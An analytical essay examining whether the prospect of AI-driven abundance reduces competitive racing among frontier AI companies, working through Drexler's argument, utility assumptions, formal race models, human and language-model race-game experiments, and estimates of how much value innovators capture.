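# Whether the prospect of AI abundance eases racing between companies as well as between states

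## The abundance argument and what it assumes about rivals

The abundance argument holds that the prospect of advanced AI multiplying total wealth many times over should lead rivals who now compete for a larger share to prefer a secure share of the far larger total to a risky bid for most of it. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out the argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a conference talk in London, and has restated it several times since. People who use it mostly have states in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies it to the United States and China, on the grounds that each country might get more from a smaller fraction of an enormous total, safely reached, than it could expect from winning a contest for the larger fraction.

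However, companies build the leading AI systems, and it is less clear that the argument works for them. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Igor Pejic describes their rivalry in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026). They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors' money. They also compete for commercial leadership, which Gan models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) as a prize that a company is more likely to win the earlier it arrives.

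Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a company would if it had no rivals or if its rivals kept to the same pace. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition can push AI companies to race even when most of them would rather be careful, because testing a system takes time and money that they could spend on being first. It is hard to say how much racing speeds up development. In a scenario Gan uses, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calculates that a common rule on research effort would lengthen this to 69 months. Those figures rest on assumed inputs, so they illustrate how large the gap could be rather than estimate it.

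### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Drexler's talk starts with two parties, A and B, who divide one unit of "stuff", so whatever A gains, B loses. Then the total grows by 50%, which would take about twelve years at the 3.5% a year that Drexler treats as typical for the world economy. Both parties can now gain at once. An equal split of the larger total, for example, would be what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. But if either party takes 90%, the other ends up with less than it had at the start, so they still have reason to fight over the division.

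With a thousandfold increase, however, one party can take 90% and still leave the other far better off than before. In Drexler's example, which he said he meant seriously, billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people on Earth have only orbital spacecraft. He argued that taking everything is then worth only a little more than having a reasonable share, and that trying to do so creates conflict that a fairer offer would not. Once the actor allows for that risk, the attempt has a negative expected value.

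The step from "a thousand times more" to "only a little more" depends on how one values wealth. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. His 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which has the same title as the talk, gives an example in which a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million.

Drexler makes the argument with diagrams, but it can also be worked through with numbers. Suppose each rival starts with 0.5, and the utility gained from ending up with x is the natural logarithm of x/0.5. If the total grows to 1.5, an equal share is 0.75, which brings a gain of ln 1.5 = 0.41, and a 90% share is 1.35, which brings a gain of ln 2.7 = 0.99. If the total grows to 1,000, the same two shares bring gains of ln 1,000 = 6.91 and ln 1,800 = 7.50.

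| Total to divide | Gain from an equal half | Gain from 90% | Gain from 10% | Highest risk of failure worth running for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 | any short of certainty |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

The difference between half and 90% is 0.59 in every row, because 90% is 1.8 times as much as 50% whatever the total, and ln 1.8 = 0.59. So abundance does not make the extra share any less attractive in itself, at least under logarithmic utility, but it does make the extra gain smaller relative to the gain that the actor risks to get it. The extra 0.59 is nearly one and a half times the gain from an equal half with 50% growth, but less than a tenth of that gain with thousandfold growth.

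The last column shows the highest chance of failure at which a rival should still reach for 90%, assuming that failure returns it to the original 0.5 because the fight has wrecked the expansion. A rival expecting 50% growth should take that gamble even if it is more likely to fail than succeed. A rival expecting thousandfold growth should refuse it unless the chance of failure is below about 8%. The acceptable risk falls gradually as growth increases, and even a tenfold expansion, which would already be extraordinary, leaves a rival willing to run a 20% risk.

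The answer is very different if the fight destroys nothing and the loser still gets 10% of the enlarged total. The size of the total then doesn't affect the decision. A bid for 90% is worth making whenever its chance of success exceeds ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Abundance therefore calms rivals with logarithmic utility only to the extent that fighting endangers the growth itself. Wars do that, and so would a race that ended in an AI catastrophe. An ordinary commercial defeat does not, because the market keeps growing and another company has most of it.

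Drexler's more recent wording is compatible with this. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws together two years of his articles, he writes that the prospect of abundance "can't eliminate competition, but can blunt incentives for existential gambles".

### One large jump or many small steps

The constant 0.59 is a small problem for the argument, since the 2024 article says the difference between 50% and 90% becomes relatively small. Drexler responds in a footnote by imagining someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. In one case, this person either stays at $100,000 or rises to $200,000. In the other, the person rises to either $100 million or $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, the doubling is worth the same in both cases, but most people would work much harder for the first doubling than for the second, which only enlarges a windfall that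 has already changed their lives. Drexler concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the decision-maker's position when evaluating it. He adds that his argument requires decision-makers to face, in effect, a single choice about one very large expansion, not a series of small choices.

A more conventional assumption gives part of the same result. Economists measure how quickly extra wealth loses its value with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that people usually have a value above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1.4, the extra value of having 90% of the total rather than an equal half shrinks as the total grows, and is less than a tenth as large with thousandfold growth as with 50% growth. If failure forfeits the expansion, the highest risk of failure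 worth running for thousandfold growth is between 1% and 2%, down from 8% with logarithmic utility. For an individual, then, the logarithmic table probably understates the argument.

The argument's assumption of a single choice is harder to get around. Seventeen successive steps of 50% growth multiply the total roughly a thousandfold, but someone who looks only one step ahead is always in the table's row for a total of 1.5, where a gamble with a 59% chance of failure is still worth taking, and never reaches the row where caution is the better choice. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line, in which companies have reason to hurry as long as the gap between them is small. A company that releases a new model every few months, and has to defend its position each time, seems closer to that description than to Drexler's single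 large decision. The argument applies to such a company only if its leaders look further ahead than the next step, which they could do.

Drexler intends the model to cover companies, since he lists the competing actors as "individuals, corporations, or nation-states". He also cautions, in another footnote to the 2024 article, that a model built on resources captures only one facet of a complex reality, even if one counts attention or market share as a resource. Market share is an awkward resource to include, because shares always add up to 100%, however much AI enlarges the market. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, notes that he says little about the trend towards models so large that only a few players can compete, or about how much economic concentration to expect as a result.

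### The conditions

For the argument to change what a rival does, these conditions need to hold, at least roughly:

- Extra wealth is worth less and less to the actor.
- The actor receives part of the general gain without having to win.
- Reaching for most of the gain is risky.
- Rank, and power over others, matter little to the actor.
- The actor can trust a promised share.

The logarithm represents the diminishing value of additional wealth. An actor who values the second billion as much as the first needs some other reason to settle for half. Drexler gives two more reasons to expect additional wealth to matter less. Some desires can be fully satisfied, after which more resources add little. Information goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others, also make up a growing share of what people want. Both reasons concern consumption, so they fit people better than organisations.

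The two-party model assumes that a rival gets part of the general gain, since A and B divide whatever there is. In practice, the losing side's 10% or 50% has to reach it through some channel, such as ownership, trade, taxation or lower prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that shared abundance is not guaranteed, and that the new wealth could end up in a few hands. An actor who expects nothing unless it wins compares 90% with zero, and has no reason to be cautious.

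Drexler argues that trying to take nearly everything is risky because it invites opposition, while an actor who aims for an outcome that others see as fair is more likely to find support. He also argues, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that nobody can have justified confidence in winning an AI race, because nobody knows what form the next algorithmic advances will take or what rivals have developed in secret. He seems right about the uncertainty, but it is a weaker deterrent because the people who decide whether to race often overrate their own chances.

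*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model of rival states in which a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause on superintelligence easier to sustain, which agrees with Drexler. But in the same model, a pause is harder to sustain when states are confident that superintelligence is possible and do not fear catastrophe enough, because the laggard becomes desperate and the front-runner self-confident. Moderate doubt that superintelligence is possible widens the range of cases in which a pause is rational. Drexler's argument, however, requires rivals to believe in the expansion before it happens. That belief is supposed to make them generous, but it could also make them hurry, and which effect is stronger depends on how much they fear a catastrophe.

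Growth can ease competition for rank but not remove it. Some goods are positional, so their value lies in having more than others have, and a larger total does not let more people come first. In a 2024 article, Drexler grants that vast wealth can mitigate this to some degree, since it makes large inequalities compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. He makes no such claim about the desire for power over other people, which he calls "problematic".

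The last condition is trust that the fair share will arrive. A rival who holds back today gets its reward later, from someone who may by then be strong enough to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that some valuable agreements fail because one party cannot credibly commit, even when it would like to. Drexler accepts the general point. He writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", and he thinks cooperation between states also requires working defences and a way to verify what the other side is doing.

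Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make AI companies more likely to develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will too: high trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperation, limited losses for a company that cooperates when others do not, limited gains from exploiting others' restraint, and large shared losses if everyone defects. Most of this list overlaps with the conditions Drexler needs, but it omits his starting point, the falling value of wealth. For much of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this but took it as a worst case, and they still found room for cooperation. So a company might hold back even if it does not value money in the way that Drexler's rivals do, provided that it has little to gain from cheating and much to lose from a general race.

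## How a company weighs a larger total against a larger share

Drexler's case for restraint depends on each gain in wealth mattering less than the last, and this is the part of his case that applies least well to companies. A company earns profits for its shareholders, and as long as it is a small part of what they own, its second $100 million of profit is worth about as much to them as its first.

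### Why economists treat companies as risk-neutral

Suppose an investor has spread $1 million evenly over 100 companies, and each company can bet its whole value on a coin toss that will either triple it or reduce it to nothing. Someone with all their savings in one of these companies might well refuse the bet. The investor who holds all 100 should want every company to accept, provided the tosses are independent. About half will win, so the portfolio will end up near $1.5 million, with almost no chance of falling below $1 million.

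Such an investor wants managers to be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff and value a 50% chance of 200 the same as a certain 100. Economists usually model races between companies this way, with each company maximising its expected profit.

Limited liability makes gambling even more attractive. Shareholders can lose what they have put into a company but don't have to pay for damage beyond that. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a project that is equally likely to earn $20 billion or to do $60 billion of damage. On average the project loses $20 billion. But the shareholders either gain $20 billion or lose $10 billion, an average gain of $5 billion. If the project does damage, the victims bear the other $50 billion. The effect is stronger the smaller a company is relative to the harm it could do, and every company is small relative to a global catastrophe.

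Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) will stop only if the racers bear the cost of ruin themselves. He calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. Limited liability is an obstacle, because a court cannot collect more than the company and its insurers have, however much it awards.

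The founders and staff of an AI company often have most of their wealth, as well as their careers, tied to it, so they have more reason to be cautious than outside shareholders do. But their share options encourage them to take risks, because an option pays out if the share price rises and costs its holder nothing more if the price collapses.

Diversification protects shareholders when gains in some companies make up for losses in others, but it can't protect them from an AI catastrophe that wrecks the economy. Such a catastrophe would hit the whole portfolio at once, and it might kill the shareholders. It therefore seems reasonable to treat them as risk-neutral about losing a market to a rival, but much less reasonable to treat them that way about a catastrophe. Most of the race models below don't distinguish between the two. They count a catastrophe only as the loss of a company's future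 profits, which probably makes companies look more willing to race than their owners should want them to be.

### The bid for 90%, with profits valued in full

In the earlier example, a rival starts with 0.5 and can either take an assured half of the enlarged total or bid for 90% of it, falling back to 0.5 if the bid fails. A risk-neutral company compares the amounts themselves instead of their logarithms. If the total is T and the chance of failure is q, the bid is better when

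(1 − q) × 0.9T + q × 0.5 > 0.5T,

which means that q has to be below 0.4T / (0.9T − 0.5).

| Total to divide | Highest acceptable chance of failure, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable chance of failure, risk-neutral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |

Abundance makes the risk-neutral company a little more careful. With a total of 1.5, a failed bidder still has 0.5, which is two thirds of the 0.75 it could have had for certain, so it loses little by failing. With a total of 1,000, the same 0.5 is a tiny fraction of the certain amount. But this effect is nearly complete once the total reaches 10, and however large the total becomes, the company should still accept any risk of failure below four ninths, or about 44%. A person with logarithmic utility, by contrast, keeps getting more cautious as the total grows.

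Limited liability makes a much riskier bid worthwhile in the last row of the table. Suppose a failed bid for 90% of 1,000 also destroys the rival's half, worth 500. If the bidder had to cover that loss, it should bid only when the chance of failure is below 29%. If the courts can take only the 0.5 it started with, the limit goes back up to 44%.

All this assumes that a failed bid destroys the growth. If the growth survives and the loser gets 10% of the total, a risk-neutral company should bid whenever it is more likely to win than lose, whatever the total. A person with logarithmic utility would want at least a 73% chance of winning. The company is more willing to gamble than the person in both cases, but the gap is much wider when a failed bid destroys the growth.

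### The original race model

The example leaves out a rival who can also bid. Much of the work on that problem builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, because precautions take time, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

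Armstrong and his co-authors gave a team's own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the amount the team loses by coming second. In equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the equilibrium probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en. More teams or more enmity make a disaster more likely.

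The model always counts success as 1, so making AI a thousand times more valuable changes nothing unless it also changes e. In these terms, the abundance argument is that growth lowers e. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, the winner takes 90% of the total, the loser gets 10%, and a disaster leaves each with 0.5. With logarithmic utility, e is 0.76 if the total is 10 and 0.29 if it is 1,000, so the probability of disaster falls from 34% to zero. For risk-neutral companies, e falls only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the probability of disaster from 47% to 44%. A more equal division would help them, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* builds on this model to study promises to share the winnings.

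A race can continue even as extra wealth matters less to the racers. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft thesis, models two teams with logarithmic utility whose use of AI raises both their consumption and the risk of extinction. As the teams get richer, they care less about winning and more about surviving. But under one set of assumed numbers, in which the loser consumes 30% less than the winner and the teams start close together, they use enough AI to multiply consumption by about a million, with about a 25% chance of survival. A planner acting for everyone would stop when consumption had multiplied by 55, with a 67% chance of survival. At the thousandfold growth that Drexler imagines, the racers would still want to go on. If the leader's initial advantage were twice as large, the race would end where the planner would stop it.

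Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, the probability of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's skill and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that information can raise or lower the danger, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they learn that they are close. It also finds that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide it.

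Companies may even race for something they expect to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the industry moves resources from safety to speed as the number of companies rises. Beyond a critical number, companies still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

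That result weakens one hope behind the abundance argument, that rivals will slow down once they see that racing is a bad gamble. A company can see this and still race, because it concludes that it would face most of the risk even if it stayed out, and would get none of the reward.

### What counts is the proportional gain

In these models each team decides once, but companies can reconsider every month. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can keep reconsidering. Each company develops its technology until it decides to stop, and it cannot restart. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Development also creates a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The danger ends once both companies have stopped developing.

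To see when a company should stop, suppose that its rival has already done so. If one more month of development would raise all its later profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, the expected value of the company changes by a factor of 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009, and it should continue. If the month would add only 1%, the factor is 0.99 and it should stop. So a company continues while the proportional increase in profit from more capability is larger than the hazard. In symbols, the condition is d(ln π)/dx > λ, where π is profit, x is capability and λ is the hazard. (Capability advances by one unit per unit of time, so the two rates are comparable.)

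The size of the profits has no effect on this decision. Multiplying them all by 1,000 adds a constant to ln π, and the constant disappears in the derivative. A company earning $1 billion a year and one earning $1 trillion a year should both accept a 2% risk for a 3% gain, because the larger company's potential gain and potential loss are both a thousand times greater.

The size of the total would matter to an owner who has logarithmic utility and also values being alive. A 3% rise in income adds the same small amount to that owner's utility at any level of wealth, while survival becomes more valuable as wealth grows. The same mechanism eventually stops Currie's racers.

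Fudenberg and Koh's main example separates the growth of profits from the contest over them. Each company earns a share of a prize that grows at rate β as its capability grows, and γ measures how strongly the division favours whoever is ahead. When the companies are level, the proportional gain from continuing is β + γ/2, which does not depend on the prize's initial size. In one illustration, β is 0.3, and the hazard of a disaster starts at 0.2 per period and grows at a rate of 0.4. If γ is 0, so that the companies split the prize evenly whatever they do, they stop after 1.0 periods, by which time the chance of a disaster is 22%. If γ is 1, they may continue for up to 3.5 periods, by which time the chance is 78%. Doubling β to 0.6 as well would raise that chance to 89%.

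The race lasts longer when profits rise faster with capability, and a company stops when it has little proportional gain left. Fudenberg and Koh show this with another example, in which capability lowers production costs and the two companies compete on how much to sell. A larger market makes them stop earlier, because their margins are already high and cutting costs further adds proportionally less to their profits. With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, development stops after at most about 0.6 periods if the highest price anyone would pay is 5 times the initial cost. If it is 9 times, the companies don't develop the technology any further.

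A company's reasons to keep developing AI therefore depend on how abundance arrives. If existing AI products make it rich and better ones would add little, it has good reason to stop developing them. But most people who predict abundance expect it to come from AI much more capable than today's. A company that believes them has reason to keep going, because the thousandfold increase depends on further development. Drexler's prospect of great wealth would then have the opposite effect to the one he intends, at least until most of the wealth had arrived.

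In the model, if each company can see immediately and perfectly what the other is doing, neither races past the date at which it would stop if its rival stopped too. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can become self-sustaining, because a company that stops loses ground before its rival has any reason to follow.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the role of trust, in a case where companies suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With moderate trust, the companies can agree to stop together, but faster monitoring can at first undermine that agreement, because each company then loses less by waiting to check that the other has stopped. Monitoring has to get faster still before a company can safely stop first and expect its rival to follow.

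### When fear of disaster is enough

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. A later model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets companies slow down, pause and resume. This is closer to what the industry calls pacing, which means holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the model, safety advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. There is a hazard only while the leading company's capability is above the safety level. The hazard can grow as capability gets further ahead, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

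A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's (β has a different meaning in the earlier paper). The companies' behaviour depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety level its actual value. The last column of the table uses one of the paper's numerical cases, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

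| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 1.0 |

When the hazard is low, the companies race because both would rather grow quickly than be safe. When it is high enough, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so constant racing cannot last. At hazard levels in between, they have a coordination problem. Both would be better off pacing, but each does best by racing if it expects the other to race. A leader that slows alone may lose little. In the example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing gets a payoff about 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout.

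The width of this middle region is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage a rival's progress does to a company's profits. If a rival's progress did no damage, the region would disappear, and the companies would race or pace according to their common interest. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the total size of the profits does not affect the result.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster harms the companies only by ending their profits. They note that counting any wider losses to society would make pacing easier to sustain. This supports the reply that shareholders and staff have more at stake than the company does, though those extra stakes help only if the people in charge take them into account.

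Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and the longer a new model stays private, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival can respond. In the theoretical model, pacing survives at moderate hazards only if this delay is below some limit, but it survives any delay if the effective hazard is high enough.

### How much of the race is a contest

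Gan tries to quantify the contest between companies with a model in which three risk-neutral companies divide their computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a stake of equal value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The earlier a company arrives, the better its odds of winning the prize. Its payoff is its chance of surviving, discounted for delay, multiplied by the sum of its stake and its expected winnings.

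The contested share is the part of the total payoff that goes only to whoever is ahead. Gan sets it at one half, so the prize is worth as much as all three stakes together. In the 90% example it is 80%, because each rival gets 10% whatever happens and they compete for the rest. If AI made both the prize and the stakes a thousand times larger, the contested share and the speed of the race would stay the same.

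The table gives Gan's main results, including those for a smaller and a larger contested share. As before, the period ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, contested share of one quarter | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
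| The same, contested share of three quarters | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If speed has no effect on who wins the prize, most of the difference between 18 and 69 months disappears. The rest remains because each company counts only its own part of the danger it creates for everyone by speeding up. Under a common rule, the companies accept one more month of delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard by more than 0.0025. A racing company accepts it only if the reduction is more than 0.083, and 0.075 of that threshold comes from the contest for the prize.

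In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cuts its capabilities research to the level set by the rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement if all three followed the rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a company that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Competitors also slow down in Gan's model, but not by much.

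Safety requirements alone also have a limited effect. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would put the rest into capabilities, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

Gan takes two of the assumed inputs, the 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities, and sets how strongly the prize depends on speed to produce that result. The contest's large role is partly a result of that choice, because the other forces in the model are too weak to produce such fast racing.

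The effect of removing the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it after making each company count all the danger it creates closes only 39%. With a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, these figures are 69% and 20%. If the probability is below about 12%, no contest of this kind could make companies race as fast as Gan assumes. The finding that a smaller contested share slows the race seems likely to hold up, but how much it would slow real companies is much less certain.

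If that is right, abundance eases racing between companies when it adds more to what each company gets whether or not it leads than to the prize for leading. In Gan's terms, the contested share falls from one half to one quarter if the prize shrinks from three times one company's stake to the size of that stake, or if every stake triples while the prize stays the same. General growth could lower the share in the second way, but it could also raise the share if the leader captured most of the growth.

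### People and language models in simulated races

All these models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices built up a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

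Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, and their payoffs show how strong the temptation to choose Unsafe is. The winner gets a prize of 100, which tied players split. A setback wipes out everything the player has earned. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99, even under the 90% maximum. But if both choose Unsafe every round under that maximum, each can expect only about 7.

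Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict who played Unsafe, but this was wrong too.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Players also tended to choose Unsafe less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind, but this result is less robust, as it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both findings need to be tested on new data because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their original predictions had failed.

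The experiment provides little direct evidence about abundance, because the prize was the same in every group. Varying the prize, or the loser's part of it, would be more informative. The danger also differs from the one in the models above. As in *To regulate or not* (2019), which set out the kind of race the game draws on, the risk falls on the player who takes it. That resembles a company ruined by its own faulty product more than a catastrophe for everyone. Still, if people respond more to a rival's last move than to a risk of losing everything, a distant prospect of shared wealth may not influence them much either.

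Pham and colleagues analysed 60 records of the two-player game for each of seven language models, with each record covering one player's moves in one race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. It was 56% for the people in the earlier experiment. The people differed a lot from one another, whereas most of the models showed a narrow range of behaviour.

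These percentages don't reliably measure how cautious each model is. Pham and colleagues tested how well a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Showing it the consequences of each choice for the current round raised its rate of Unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed.

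The wording of the instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, much as the human players did. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

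## How much of the gain from AI its developers keep

Companies compete for profits, which may not grow with total wealth. Gan's model takes the prize for leading as given. In practice, the size of that prize depends on how much of AI's value developers can charge for, and competition can make that share very small.

Economists call the rest consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to its user and costs 5 to supply. If only one company sells it, that company can charge just under 100, so it makes a profit of about 95 and the user gains almost nothing. Suppose a second company can supply an identical service, also for 5. At any price above 5, either company can win the customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to 5. Neither company makes a profit, and the user has a surplus of 95.

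Making the service a thousand times more valuable does not raise these two companies' profits. It is now worth 100,000 to the user, but it still costs 5 to provide and still sells for 5. The public can therefore receive the benefits of abundance largely through low prices, and society can become much richer while a developer with no advantage over its rivals earns almost nothing.

A developer with an advantage earns more. If its service is worth 110 to the user, its rival's is worth 100, and each costs 5 to provide, the rival can cut its price to 5. That would leave the user a gain of 95, so the leader can charge just under 15. Its profit is about 10, the difference in value between the two services. If both services become a thousand times more valuable, that profit rises to about 10,000, and the rival still earns nothing.

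Price competition therefore has two opposite effects on racing. It reduces the profit available, and if that profit no longer covers the cost of developing the next model, some companies will drop out. But it also raises the contested share to 100%, because only the leader earns anything. For companies that stay in the race, the second effect probably matters more, since multiplying all profits by the same number doesn't change the decision to race in most of the models above.

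The people who own and run an AI developer also use AI, so they benefit from cheap AI whichever company wins. As individuals, they meet Drexler's condition that an actor rece ​ive part of the general gain without having to win. But that benefit never appears in the company's accounts, whereas a state can tax the gains wherever they arise.

### Nordhaus's estimate for past innovations

The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business, excluding farming, kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations to society between 1948 and 2001. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), he examined whether improvements in productivity led mainly to higher profits or to lower prices. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, so the 2.2% is in addition to that return.

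The figure combines two estimates. Innovators keep about 7% of an innovation's value in the first year, and their extra profits then shrink by about 20% a year as patents expire, imitators arrive and better products replace the original. If an innovation is worth 100 a year to society, the innovator keeps 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and less than 1 by the tenth, while society continues to benefit.

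A writer for the economics site Econlib (2004) was not very surprised by the result but could not follow how Nordhaus had reached 2.2% and would have preferred a range, which seems fair. With a discount rate of about 9%, which roughly reproduces Nordhaus's figure, the share would rise to about 3% if the extra profits shrank by 10% a year instead of 20%, and to only 7% if they never shrank. A follow-up, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction of the gain.

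The share innovators keep also varies widely around the average. Drug makers with strong patents may keep much of the value they create, while the inventors of better weather forecasting, which relies on public knowledge, earn nothing extra. Bridgman, an economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that fast productivity growth has coincided with rising markups, the gap between prices and costs. That suggests companies may keep more than usual during a technological boom. But economists have to infer markups, and they disagree about how much markups have risen.

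Nordhaus applied his estimate to the internet boom. If computer, software and telecommunications companies could have kept 90% of the value of faster innovation, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. At the 2.2% he estimated for the whole economy, they should have risen by about $400 billion. He suggested that investors may have overestimated how much of the gain companies could keep. In that industry, new companies could enter easily, and information was expensive to produce but cheap to copy. AI is also expensive to produce and cheap to copy, but training a leading model costs far more than starting a website did. That makes entry harder, so 2.2% may be too low for frontier developers.

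### What users of AI pay

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked the cheapest model that reached a given benchmark score and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for newer models using more tokens. They found that, for the most cost-effective models, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

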